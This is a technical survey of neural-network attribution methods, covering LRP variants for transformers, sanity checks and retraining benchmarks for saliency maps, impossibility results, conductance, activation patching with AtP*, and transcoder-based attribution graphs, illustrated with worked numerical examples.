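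Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ · xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))

where zⱼ is the sum of all the contributions xᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they get 2 · 6/4 = 3 and 2 · (−2)/4 = −1. The small number ε prevents division by zero when contributions cancel. At a ReLU or similar function, relevance passes through unchanged, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains.

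Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the inputs by assuming that each neuron's relevance should be shared among its own inputs in proportion to what they contributed. It needs only one backward pass. Wang and colleagues note that, if the stabilizing term ε is ignored, this rule gives the same result as gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. Variants of LRP differ mainly in the rules they use elsewhere.

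### Attribution in transformers

Transformers need other rules because they contain operations that aren't weighted sums with fixed weights. A normalization layer, for example, divides a token's activations by a measure of their overall size. Doubling all the activations leaves the result almost unchanged, so gradient times input gives contributions that nearly cancel out. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, cite a calculation by Ali and colleagues (2022) in which about 99% of the relevance can disappear in such a layer. They adopt Ali and colleagues' remedy of treating the divisor as a constant, so that relevance passes through unchanged.

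Attention layers multiply the attention weights, which set how much information each token receives from the others, by the values, which contain that information. Both the weights and the values depend on the input. CP-LRP, the method of Ali and colleagues, treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax that produced them, using a linear approximation.

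Achtibat and colleagues scored each method by removing the parts of an input in order of attribution. A method scores higher if the output falls quickly when the highest-ranked parts are removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked parts are removed first.

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2 7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 4.05 |
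| KernelSHAP (approximate Shapley values) | 4.71 | too costly |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP scored highest in both columns. On images, most of its lead over CP-LRP came from using a different rule for the weighted sums, which reduces noise. CP-LRP scored 6.06 with the same rule. LRP also takes less computation on long texts, because it needs about one backward pass for any number of tokens, while removing tokens one at a time takes 2,000 runs for a 2,000-token prompt.

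*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which makes LRP easier to apply because it doesn't depend on a particular architecture. It applies the rules to the individual operations that the software records for computing gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules on forecasting models and averages the absolute relevances over many inputs to give each input variable one overall score. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies LRP to the failures of language models on realistic benchmarks. One backward pass gives the relevance of the hidden states in every layer, but tracing how relevance flows between them takes many more passes.

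Other methods for language models still remove or replace parts of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes two of them. Value Zeroing sets a token's representation to zero and measures the effect, which takes many runs. ReAGent uses a second language model to find plausible replacement words. A language model writes one token at a time, so a long answer needs a separate attribution for each token.

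Attention weights are an alternative that needs little extra compute because the model already calculates them, but on their own they don't always reflect what affected the output. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, a method that learns how to turn attention weights into attributions. On Llama 3.1 8B, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass, while a method based on removing passages needed at least 32 forward passes to do about as well.

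A weakness of AttnLRP's equal split is that when three quantities are multiplied, their attributions depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example f = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ with the input (2, 3, 4) and the output 24. If the network computes (x₁ · x₂) · x₃, then x₃ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each. If it computes x₁ · (x₂ · x₃), then x₁ gets 12 instead. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each input 8 in both cases.

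AttnLRP breaks the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires two networks that always give the same outputs to have the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that earlier versions of LRP break it too, while Shapley-based methods satisfy it. You et al. also built two small attention networks that computed the same function in different orders, and AttnLRP's attributions for the two had a correlation of only 0.79.

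You et al. compared several attribution methods with leave-one-out on BERT. For short film-review sentences, CP-LRP's attributions had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, AttnLRP's 0.22 and integrated gradients' −0.05. They trace AttnLRP's lower correlation to its treatment of the softmax, especially in the middle and later layers. On full-length reviews, the two versions of LRP had about equal correlations, 0.26 and 0.25.

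These correlations show which method best matches leave-one-out, which isn't necessarily correct itself. In a long review, several words may express the same opinion, so removing one changes little, as with the puppy's two ears. When You and colleagues removed words from the full-length reviews in order of attribution, a test similar to the one for AttnLRP, leave-one-out scored 3.14, AttnLRP 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75.

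## Tests and limits of input attribution

Nobody knows how much each pixel or word truly contributed to a network's output, so researchers can't check an attribution against the right answer. They can still check whether it has properties that any useful attribution needs. For example, an attribution should depend on the network. If a saliency map stays the same after someone erases everything the network learned, it can't be used to explain what the network learned.

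### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests of saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency map with the original after each step. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. Such a network can memorise the wrong labels (theirs reached over 95% training accuracy), but it can only guess on new images. If its map looks the same as that of a network trained on the correct labels, the map gives no information about how images relate to labels.

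The researchers measured the similarity between two attribution maps with the Spearman rank correlation, once with signed values and once with absolute values. They also used SSIM, which compares local structure in two images, and a correlation between the edge directions in the maps.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into pieces |
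| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the digit still stands out |

Adebayo and colleagues judged that the first two methods passed, but that guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, the combined map that had shown the tiger cat's stripes.

The methods in the third row gave a split result because they multiply the gradient by the input. For example, suppose four pixels have values (0, 1, 0.8, 0). If a trained network has gradients (0.3, 0.5, 0.4, −0.2), gradient times input gives (0, 0.5, 0.32, 0). If a random network has gradients (−0.4, −0.6, 0.5, 0.1), it gives (0, −0.6, 0.4, 0). The absolute values rank the pixels in the same order for both networks, so their Spearman correlation is 1. The correlation of the signed values is −0.33. A person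 looking at the two maps sees the same two bright pixels. In the experiment, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception-v3 had random weights.

The choice of similarity measure also matters for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM passed the test, but on Inception-v3 its SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of guided backpropagation. Its maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high regardless of which regions they highlight.

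Even plain gradients can trace the outlines in an image when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues show why with a network that applies one 3×3 filter, then a ReLU, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearest ReLUs are active. In an evenly lit patch, all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, their states differ, so the gradient changes and the edge appears on the map. An ordinary edge detector produces pictures much like some saliency maps without using a network. Someone who sees a neatly outlined bird on a map may therefore conclude that the network used the bird, even though the outline comes from edges in the photograph.

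In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran integrated gradients with and without the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). On an Inception network, the maps without the factor looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM scores were about half those of the full method. On BERT, both versions changed as soon as the first layer had random weights. A token's embedding has no visible outline to carry over, and the method sums positive and negative scores across the embedding's dimensions, so much of the factor's effect cancels. The failure on images therefore doesn't extend to text, at least for this one sentiment classifier.

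### Whether the task decides the outcome

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images made some of these failures likely. An MNIST image contains only a handwritten digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may highlight it too. The maps then look alike even if the method does depend on the network. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the problem, since many show a single centred object.

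Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which a trained network should use only part of the image. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained network and one with random weights.

Two other tasks put two objects in one image. In the first, each digit image also contained a rectangle, a circle or no added shape, and one network learned to identify the digit while another learned to identify the shape. In the second, each image paired small ImageNet photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label was the class from the first group (here, espresso). A ResNet18 reached about 77% accuracy on the pairs. Its maps covered only the espresso, while those of a random network and of the same ResNet18 before this training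 covered both photographs. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation did equally well.

These examples show that guided backpropagation depends at least somewhat on the network, but they are too limited to justify using it generally. Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods, randomized only the weights and presented example maps without similarity scores. On ordinary photographs, guided backpropagation still gives almost the same map for a random network, so a user can't tell from the map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld make a stronger case that the sanity checks can't show which method is better if both pass on a suitable task, and that tasks with a known answer are more useful for comparing them. Benchmarks in which researchers plant a hidden trigger, or trojan, in a network also have a known answer.

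### Removing pixels and retraining

Deletion tests, such as the one Achtibat and colleagues used for AttnLRP, can mislead because a photograph with a third of its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training data. The output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018):

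1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with a constant value.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat with other percentages, and with randomly chosen pixels for comparison.

When a new network is trained on images with pixels removed, the gaps are part of its training distribution. If removing the pixels ranked highest by the attribution lowers accuracy more than removing random pixels does, the attribution found pixels that carry information about the class.

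*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports ROAR results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP (an approximation to Shapley values), accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that integrated gradients did poorly on CIFAR-10, even though the method satisfies its axioms. Both studies used only small images because ROAR needs so many training runs.

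A poor ROAR score is harder to interpret than a good one, because the retrained network is not the one that the attribution explained. Suppose every Labrador in the data wears a red collar and the original network recognises Labradors by the collar alone. An accurate attribution ranks the collar first. With the collar removed, the new network learns to use the ears instead and accuracy hardly changes, so ROAR would score a correct attribution as bad. ROAR measures how much information about the class only the removed pixels held, rather than which pixels the original network used.

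ROAR also seems to give blurry maps better scores. The 2021 study suggested that Grad-CAM outperformed InputIBA, the study's own method, only because Grad-CAM's maps were smoother, and smoothing InputIBA's maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found a persistent bias linked to blurriness in both ROAR and a related test, ROAD. A plausible reason is that a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but not a whole missing patch.

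### Deletion tests on language models

Retraining a large language model for each method and each level of removal would take far too much compute, so recent evaluations delete text from prompts and accept that the resulting inputs may be unlike the model's training data. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes the two usual tests and applies them to open models including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen2.5 32B. The deletion test sets the most important tokens to zero. The other test keeps those tokens and sets the rest to zero, and the probability of the model's answer should stay high.

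Softer versions of these tests keep part of each token's information, and more of it for tokens with higher scores. This can favour a method just because its scores are higher overall. If one method's scores average 0.3 and another's 0.6, the second leaves about twice as much of the prompt intact, so the output changes less even if its ranking of tokens is no better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* corrects this by making every method retain the same amount. Under the corrected tests, the methods differed in how they distributed their scores across tokens as well as in how well they performed. Some picked out a small set of tokens that was enough for the answer, some spread their scores over more of the relevant text, and some gave high scores almost everywhere.

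Language models also contain a great deal of information that isn't in the prompt. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests attributions by removing source sentences from the prompt and checking whether the model's new text still supports the original statement. Removal had a limited effect for all the methods, because the models could generate plausible text from what they had learned in training. If a model has learned where a scientist was born, deleting the sentence that gives the birthplace may not change the answer, even if the model used that sentence when it was there.

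CAGE, which attributes a model's output to the tokens it has already written as well as to the prompt, showed the clearest improvement in these evaluations. When a model solves a problem in steps, the final answer may depend on the prompt mostly through those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) adds CAGE to five existing attribution methods and compares each with its original version on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. CAGE improved the results in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by an average of 11%. The average improvement on mathematics problems was 16%. The consistency is impressive, but the team was testing its own method, and both of its measures rely on altered prompts.

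*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful, for a given kind of change to the input, if its scores predict the effect of that change within a set tolerance and the model can handle the changed inputs properly. Gradient methods fail the first condition because sensitivity to a tiny change doesn't predict the effect of removing a whole word. Deletion methods fail the second because they give the model unfamiliar inputs. The paper proposes including masked text in training so that the model is familiar with masked words. Like ROAR, this removes the unfamiliarity, but it takes only one training run and the model being explained is the one in use. It doesn't help with models already trained in the ordinary way.

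### When methods disagree

Because there is no agreed test, it matters how often the methods conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84% of whom said they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. That figure does not measure how many predictions have conflicting explanations. Methods can also differ considerably on a single prediction. In You and colleagues' comparison on short film reviews, integrated gradients had almost no correlation with leave-one-out.

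Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. For min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit differently because they use different definitions of a contribution. But someone with no reason to prefer either definition has little basis for choosing between the conflicting explanations.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different attribution methods agree more about it. This changes the model to suit the explanations. It may simplify the model in a useful way, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

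### Why a complete attribution can mislead

Feature attributions may not show how a model's output would change if one feature moved slightly from its present value, for example whether a small rise in an applicant's income would raise the model's estimate that the loan is safe. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients or Shapley values, no rule for interpreting the attributions can guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing.

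A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider three models made of straight pieces:

| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.9 | At 1 | At 1.1 | Attribution | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −1 |

By completeness, the attribution is 1 in all three cases. Yet near the input, one model's output rises, one stays flat and one falls. An attribution of 0 doesn't show that the output is flat near the input either. A model that outputs 1 at 0, 0.9 at 0.9 and 1 at 1 has an attribution of 0, although its output is rising at the input.

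Suppose a user who sees an attribution of 1 answers "falling" with probability 0.3 and "rising" otherwise. The answer is right with probability 0.3 for the falling model and 0.7 for the rising one. Whatever probability the user chooses, the two add up to 1, exactly as they would for someone who tossed a weighted coin without looking at the attribution. The theorem states this as

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

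where specificity is the lowest probability of a right answer among models with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest among models with the other. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because in a model that only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with linear pieces elsewhere, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size meet. The attribution can then take any value, because the model can be changed far from the input without affecting its behaviour nearby.

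This is a worst-case result, like Geirhos and colleagues' theorem on feature visualization, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a standard program for approximating Shapley values, were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a simple weighted sum around the input) did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing.

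Several uses of attribution remain valid despite the theorem. Attributions can still explain how the output came to differ from the baseline's, provided one accepts the method's way of dividing the difference. They also reveal how a model behaves if it is a plain weighted sum of its inputs. Gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they are reliable for small enough changes to the input. However, a positive integrated-gradients score does not imply that increasing that input would raise the output.

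Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question precisely and then test it by changing the feature and rerunning the model. For example, a user might want to know whether a change of up to 5% in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect with five randomly chosen values, and no false alarms. For ten watermark pixels that can all vary at once, exceeding 90% takes about 20,000 runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so users have to narrow the question before testing a whole photograph.

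### Rankings that change with retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, make a different claim: when features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete. They rank features by their average importance over a dataset, not pixels in one image. A faithful ranking follows the model's own attributions. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking puts every pair in order, without ties, which has nothing to do with the completeness axiom. (The preprint also reports Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. They proved no such thing, and integrated gradients has both properties.)

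If a lender trains the same kind of model twice with different random seeds, income may get a higher attribution than the debt-to-income ratio in one model and a lower one in the other. A stable and complete ranking must put the two features in the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. This proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when models disagree in this way.

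It assumes that two such models exist, which correlation alone doesn't guarantee. To derive their existence, Caraker and colleagues assume that the features play interchangeable roles in the data and that training favours neither. They also need exact ties to have probability zero, and describe their argument for this as informal. Their data include a counterexample to the broad reading of their title. In a set of Lending Club loans, a person's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order of importance was stable because age mattered about three times as much.

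The authors checked their results in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. The 305 theorems and lemmas rest on 16 axioms, though the central result needs only the assumption about opposite rankings. The check makes an error of logic very unlikely, and formalizing the results exposed two contradictions in an earlier set of axioms. But Lean can't establish that real training produces opposite rankings, or that the axioms describe real models. One axiom makes a feature's attribution proportional to how often the model uses it, but in decision-tree models trained on breast cancer data, the ratio between the two varied by 35% to 66%.

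In the experiments, 52 of 77 public datasets had at least one correlated pair of features that changed order in more than 10% of 20 retrained tree models. In the breast cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order 48% of the time. Small neural networks were even less stable, with 87% of all pairs above the 10% threshold. When attributions were recomputed for one fixed network, only 11% of pairs exceeded that threshold, so most of the instability came from retraining, not from noise in the attribution method.

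The proposed remedy is to average the attributions of many retrained models and report a tie when the order is unclear. According to the preprint's summary, averaging 25 models brings the rate of order changes below 1%. That held for artificial data, but the two measures of tumour size still changed order 30% of the time with 25 models. The rate was zero with 50 models, perhaps only because the researchers had 50 in total to draw from.

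Someone explaining a single network already in use doesn't need a feature ranking that is stable across retraining, so the ranking can be both faithful and complete. Instability matters when a researcher uses one model's attributions to claim that tumour perimeter predicts cancer better than tumour area, since training with another random seed might have reversed the order.

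## Attribution between neurons

The same calculations that attribute an output to pixels or words also work inside a network, where the result to explain is the activation of a hidden unit. A researcher can attribute a floppy-ear detector in mixed4d to the channels of the layer before, and then attribute those channels to still earlier ones. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the same linear rule here as for class logits, activation times gradient. For an earlier unit s and a later unit t,

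contribution of s to t = s · ∂t/∂s

The article adds these contributions up by position or by channel. Suppose the earlier layer has two positions and two channels:

| | Channel A | Channel B | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total for the channel | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The two largest contributions are both at position 1, but they cancel, so the position totals make it look as if nothing there mattered. The channel totals show that A supports the later unit and B opposes it, but not at which positions. In the article's display, readers can click a channel to see which earlier channels contributed most to it and which later channels it supports most.

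### How firm the ground is

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that attribution can be path-dependent, but argue that this is clearly no concern between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. They believe that attribution is "on firm grounding here", apart from technicalities about correlated inputs. A single unit is enough to test the claim:

y = ReLU(2a − b − 4)

With a = 3 and b = 1, the sum inside the ReLU is 1, so y = 1. The gradients are 2 and −1, so the rule assigns 6 to a and −1 to b. But setting a to zero only lowers y from 1 to 0, because y can't fall below zero, so the rule overstates the effect by a factor of six. The rule is exact for b, since removing b raises y from 1 to 2.

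The credit also depends on the order in which a and b change. Starting from a = b = 0, changing a first raises y to 2, and changing b then lowers it to 1. If b changes first, y stays at 0, and changing a then raises it to 1. So a gets a credit of 2 in the first order and 1 in the second, while b gets −1 in the first and 0 in the second.

The claim does hold for the sum before the ReLU, called the preactivation, where a contributes exactly 6, b exactly −1 and the bias −4, regardless of order. Attribution between adjacent layers is therefore reliable as an account of what went into the sum, but not as a prediction of what would happen without one of the inputs.

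Inactive units are a further problem. With a = 2.4 and b = 1, the preactivation is −0.2, so y is 0. The gradient is also 0, so the rule assigns b an attribution of 0, even though y would be 0.8 without b. The layers in the article also aren't quite adjacent in this sense, because many paths from one Inception module to the next go through two convolutions, each with its own ReLU.

### Conductance

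Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend integrated gradients to hidden units. As the input moves from a baseline x′ to its real value x, part of the change in the output f passes through each hidden unit s. They call that part the unit's conductance:

conductance of s = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂s · ∂s/∂xᵢ) dα

Both gradients are taken at x′ + α(x − x′). *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) shows that this quantity equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, which makes it easier to program. The program multiplies the change in s by the gradient of f with respect to s at each small step along the line, and adds up the results.

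Suppose the toy unit's inputs rise together in five equal steps, a from 0 to 3 and b from 0 to 1. The first four steps contribute nothing, because the preactivation doesn't reach zero until a = 2.4 and b = 0.8. In the last step, a grows by 0.6 and b by 0.2, so a contributes 0.6 · 2 = 1.2 and b contributes 0.2 · (−1) = −0.2.

| Method | Credit to a | Credit to b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 6 | −1 | 5 |
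| Conductance | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Fall in y when the unit is set to zero | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Conductances in a layer always add up to the change in the output, here 1. They don't have to match ablation, and for b the simple rule comes closer. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the overshoot with max(s − 1, 0). (They put s slightly below 1, where the gradient is actually 0, so the example needs a value slightly above it. At s = 1.1 the output is 0.1, the simple rule gives 1.1 and conductance gives 0.1.)

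They compared the methods on GoogLeNet with 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph they removed the ten highest-ranked channels one at a time. The fall in the class logit correlated at 0.92 with activation times gradient, 0.79 with conductance and 0.07 with activation alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the test favours activation times gradient, because removing one channel at a time is much like taking a gradient. Correlation also can't detect errors of scale, so a rule that made every contribution exactly six times too large would still score 1.

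Conductance did better at finding channels that are typical of a class. In four tasks, classifiers had to tell five classes apart using only a few selected channels. With five channels, their average accuracy was 69% for channels chosen by conductance and 57% for those chosen by activation times gradient. With 20 channels, it was 88% and 84%. On average, removing the 3.7 channels with the highest conductance, out of 5,484, was enough to change the network's prediction.

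### Activation patching

Setting a unit to zero may give the later layers a combination of activations that never occurs in practice. Activation patching uses a second input instead. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of a prompt that lists the city Barcelona and asks for its country, paired with the same prompt about Beijing:

1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and store the activation of the unit under study.
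2. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt and record the log probability of "Spain".
3. Run the Barcelona prompt again with the stored activation in place of the unit's own.
4. Record how much the log probability of "Spain" changes.

Patching measures a causal effect, but the result depends on the pair of prompts. If both prompts ask about countries, a unit that detects such questions is probably about equally active in both, so patching it changes little, even if the model's output depends heavily on it. To study that unit, a researcher has to pair the prompt with one about something else.

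Researchers also patch in the other direction, putting a Barcelona activation into the Beijing run. This tests whether the unit is sufficient to restore the answer "Spain", whereas the procedure above tests whether the unit is necessary for that answer.

Each unit needs its own run of the model. Counting each neuron separately at every token, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

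estimated effect of s = (s in the other run − s in this run) · ∂L/∂s

Here L is the quantity of interest, such as the log probability of "Spain". The formula is the linear rule with a difference in activation in place of the activation itself. For the toy unit, if a is 3 in this run and 2.8 in the other, the estimated change in y is −0.4, which is exact. If a is 1 in the other run, the estimate is −4, but the real change is −1.

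Overestimates like that are fairly harmless, because researchers can patch the highest-ranked units one by one and discard those that don't matter. Missed effects are harder to find, because researchers would have to patch every unit. For example, if a is 1 in this run and 3 in the other, y rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient is 0 and so is the estimate.

### Two ways to miss an important unit

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of missed units in language models and designed a correction for each. They call the corrected method AtP\*.

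The first cause is saturated attention. Each head in an attention layer gives every token a query and a key. The head scores how well one token's query matches another's key, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If there are only two tokens and the first scores d higher than the second, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If d is 6 in one run and 0 in the other, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498. But the curve is almost flat at d = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is only −0.015.

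The correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, it would multiply the true change of −0.498 by the gradient of L with respect to the attention weight. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a unit raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the real value.

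To prevent this, AtP\* repeats the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, then adds up the absolute values and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a model with ten layers, blocking the later layer in the example gives 1.00, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The combined estimate is 1.08/9 = 0.12. The average won't always be this close to the real effect, but it keeps the unit from dropping out of the ranking.

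Cancellation between direct and indirect effects doesn't explain every case. Of the three worst misses among neurons that this correction fixed, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important units with less computation than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of units, and AtP\* found some that the plain method missed. When they averaged over many pairs of prompts, the correction for cancellation helped less, because effects that cancel on one pair often don't on another. They recommend AtP\* for a single pair, the attention correction alone for attention heads over many pairs, and the plain method for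 neurons over many pairs. They compared only how the methods rank units, not how accurately they estimate the sizes of effects.

Another repair, based on integrated gradients, is to average the gradient over several points between the two activations. When a goes from 3 to 1 in the toy unit, the gradient is 2 for the first quarter of the way, until a reaches 2.5, and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Multiplied by the change of −2, this gives −1, the exact effect. Four evenly spaced points (2.75, 2.25, 1.75 and 1.25) are enough here. The attention example needs more, because most of the change happens near the far end. Each point takes another pass through the model, and following a separate line for each unit would make the method slow. Moving all the units of a layer together keeps it fast, but it then estimates each unit's contribution to a joint change rather than the effect of patching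 that unit alone.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes screening all attention heads with plain attribution patching, flagging doubtful estimates with a reliability score, and recomputing only those with a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes. The correction works well on gentle curves. For the saturated weight above, though, a second-order estimate taken at the saturated end would be only −0.059, still far from −0.498. The correction is also zero on either side of a ReLU's threshold.

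### Transcoders in place of MLP layers

Patching identifies important units but doesn't show what passes between them. Researchers want a diagram in which each unit is interpretable and each arrow has a size. Components from sparse autoencoders are more interpretable than most neurons, but it is hard to assign sizes to the arrows between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a component is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. How strongly one component affects another across an MLP layer therefore depends on the state of all those neurons.

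A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. It is built like a sparse autoencoder, except that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Each component reads from the residual stream along one direction (its encoder) and writes to it along another (its decoder). If one component writes along (1, 0.5) and a later one reads along (0.8, −0.2), the connection between them is 1 · 0.8 + 0.5 · (−0.2) = 0.7, regardless of the neurons' activations.

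In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use cross-layer transcoders, in which each component reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest they trained for a small 18-layer model had 10 million components, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million components, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

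When transcoder components replaced all the MLP layers of the small model, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest prompts, since it covered only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, this level of agreement is too low for the modified model to substitute for the original without further adjustment.

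### Building an attribution graph

The adjustment is to build a separate replacement for each prompt and force it to agree with the model there:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store its attention weights, its MLP outputs and the divisors in its normalization layers.
2. Replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's predictions.
3. Wherever a prediction is wrong, add the difference back as an error term.
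4. Hold the attention weights and the divisors at their stored values.
5. Compute the contribution of each active component, token embedding and error term to every later component and to the output logits.

After step 3, the replacement has exactly the same activations and output as the model on this prompt. After step 4, the only nonlinearities left are the thresholds of the components. For example, if a head gives an earlier token a weight of 0.6, that weight is now a constant, so the head multiplies whatever it copies from that token by 0.6.

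The contribution, or edge, from component s to component t is the activation of s times a weight that adds up all the routes between them:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

This is activation times gradient again, using the gradient of t's preactivation. Suppose t has edges of 2.1 from one component, −0.4 from another, 0.6 from a token and 0.3 from an error term. Ignoring any bias, these add up to t's preactivation, 2.6. The construction makes the 2018 claim about firm ground true across many layers, but only for preactivations and only while the attention weights stay fixed. If t has a threshold of 1 and the component that contributes 2.1 is removed, the preactivation falls to 0.5, which is below the threshold, so t's activation drops from 2.6 to 0 rather than falling by 2.1.

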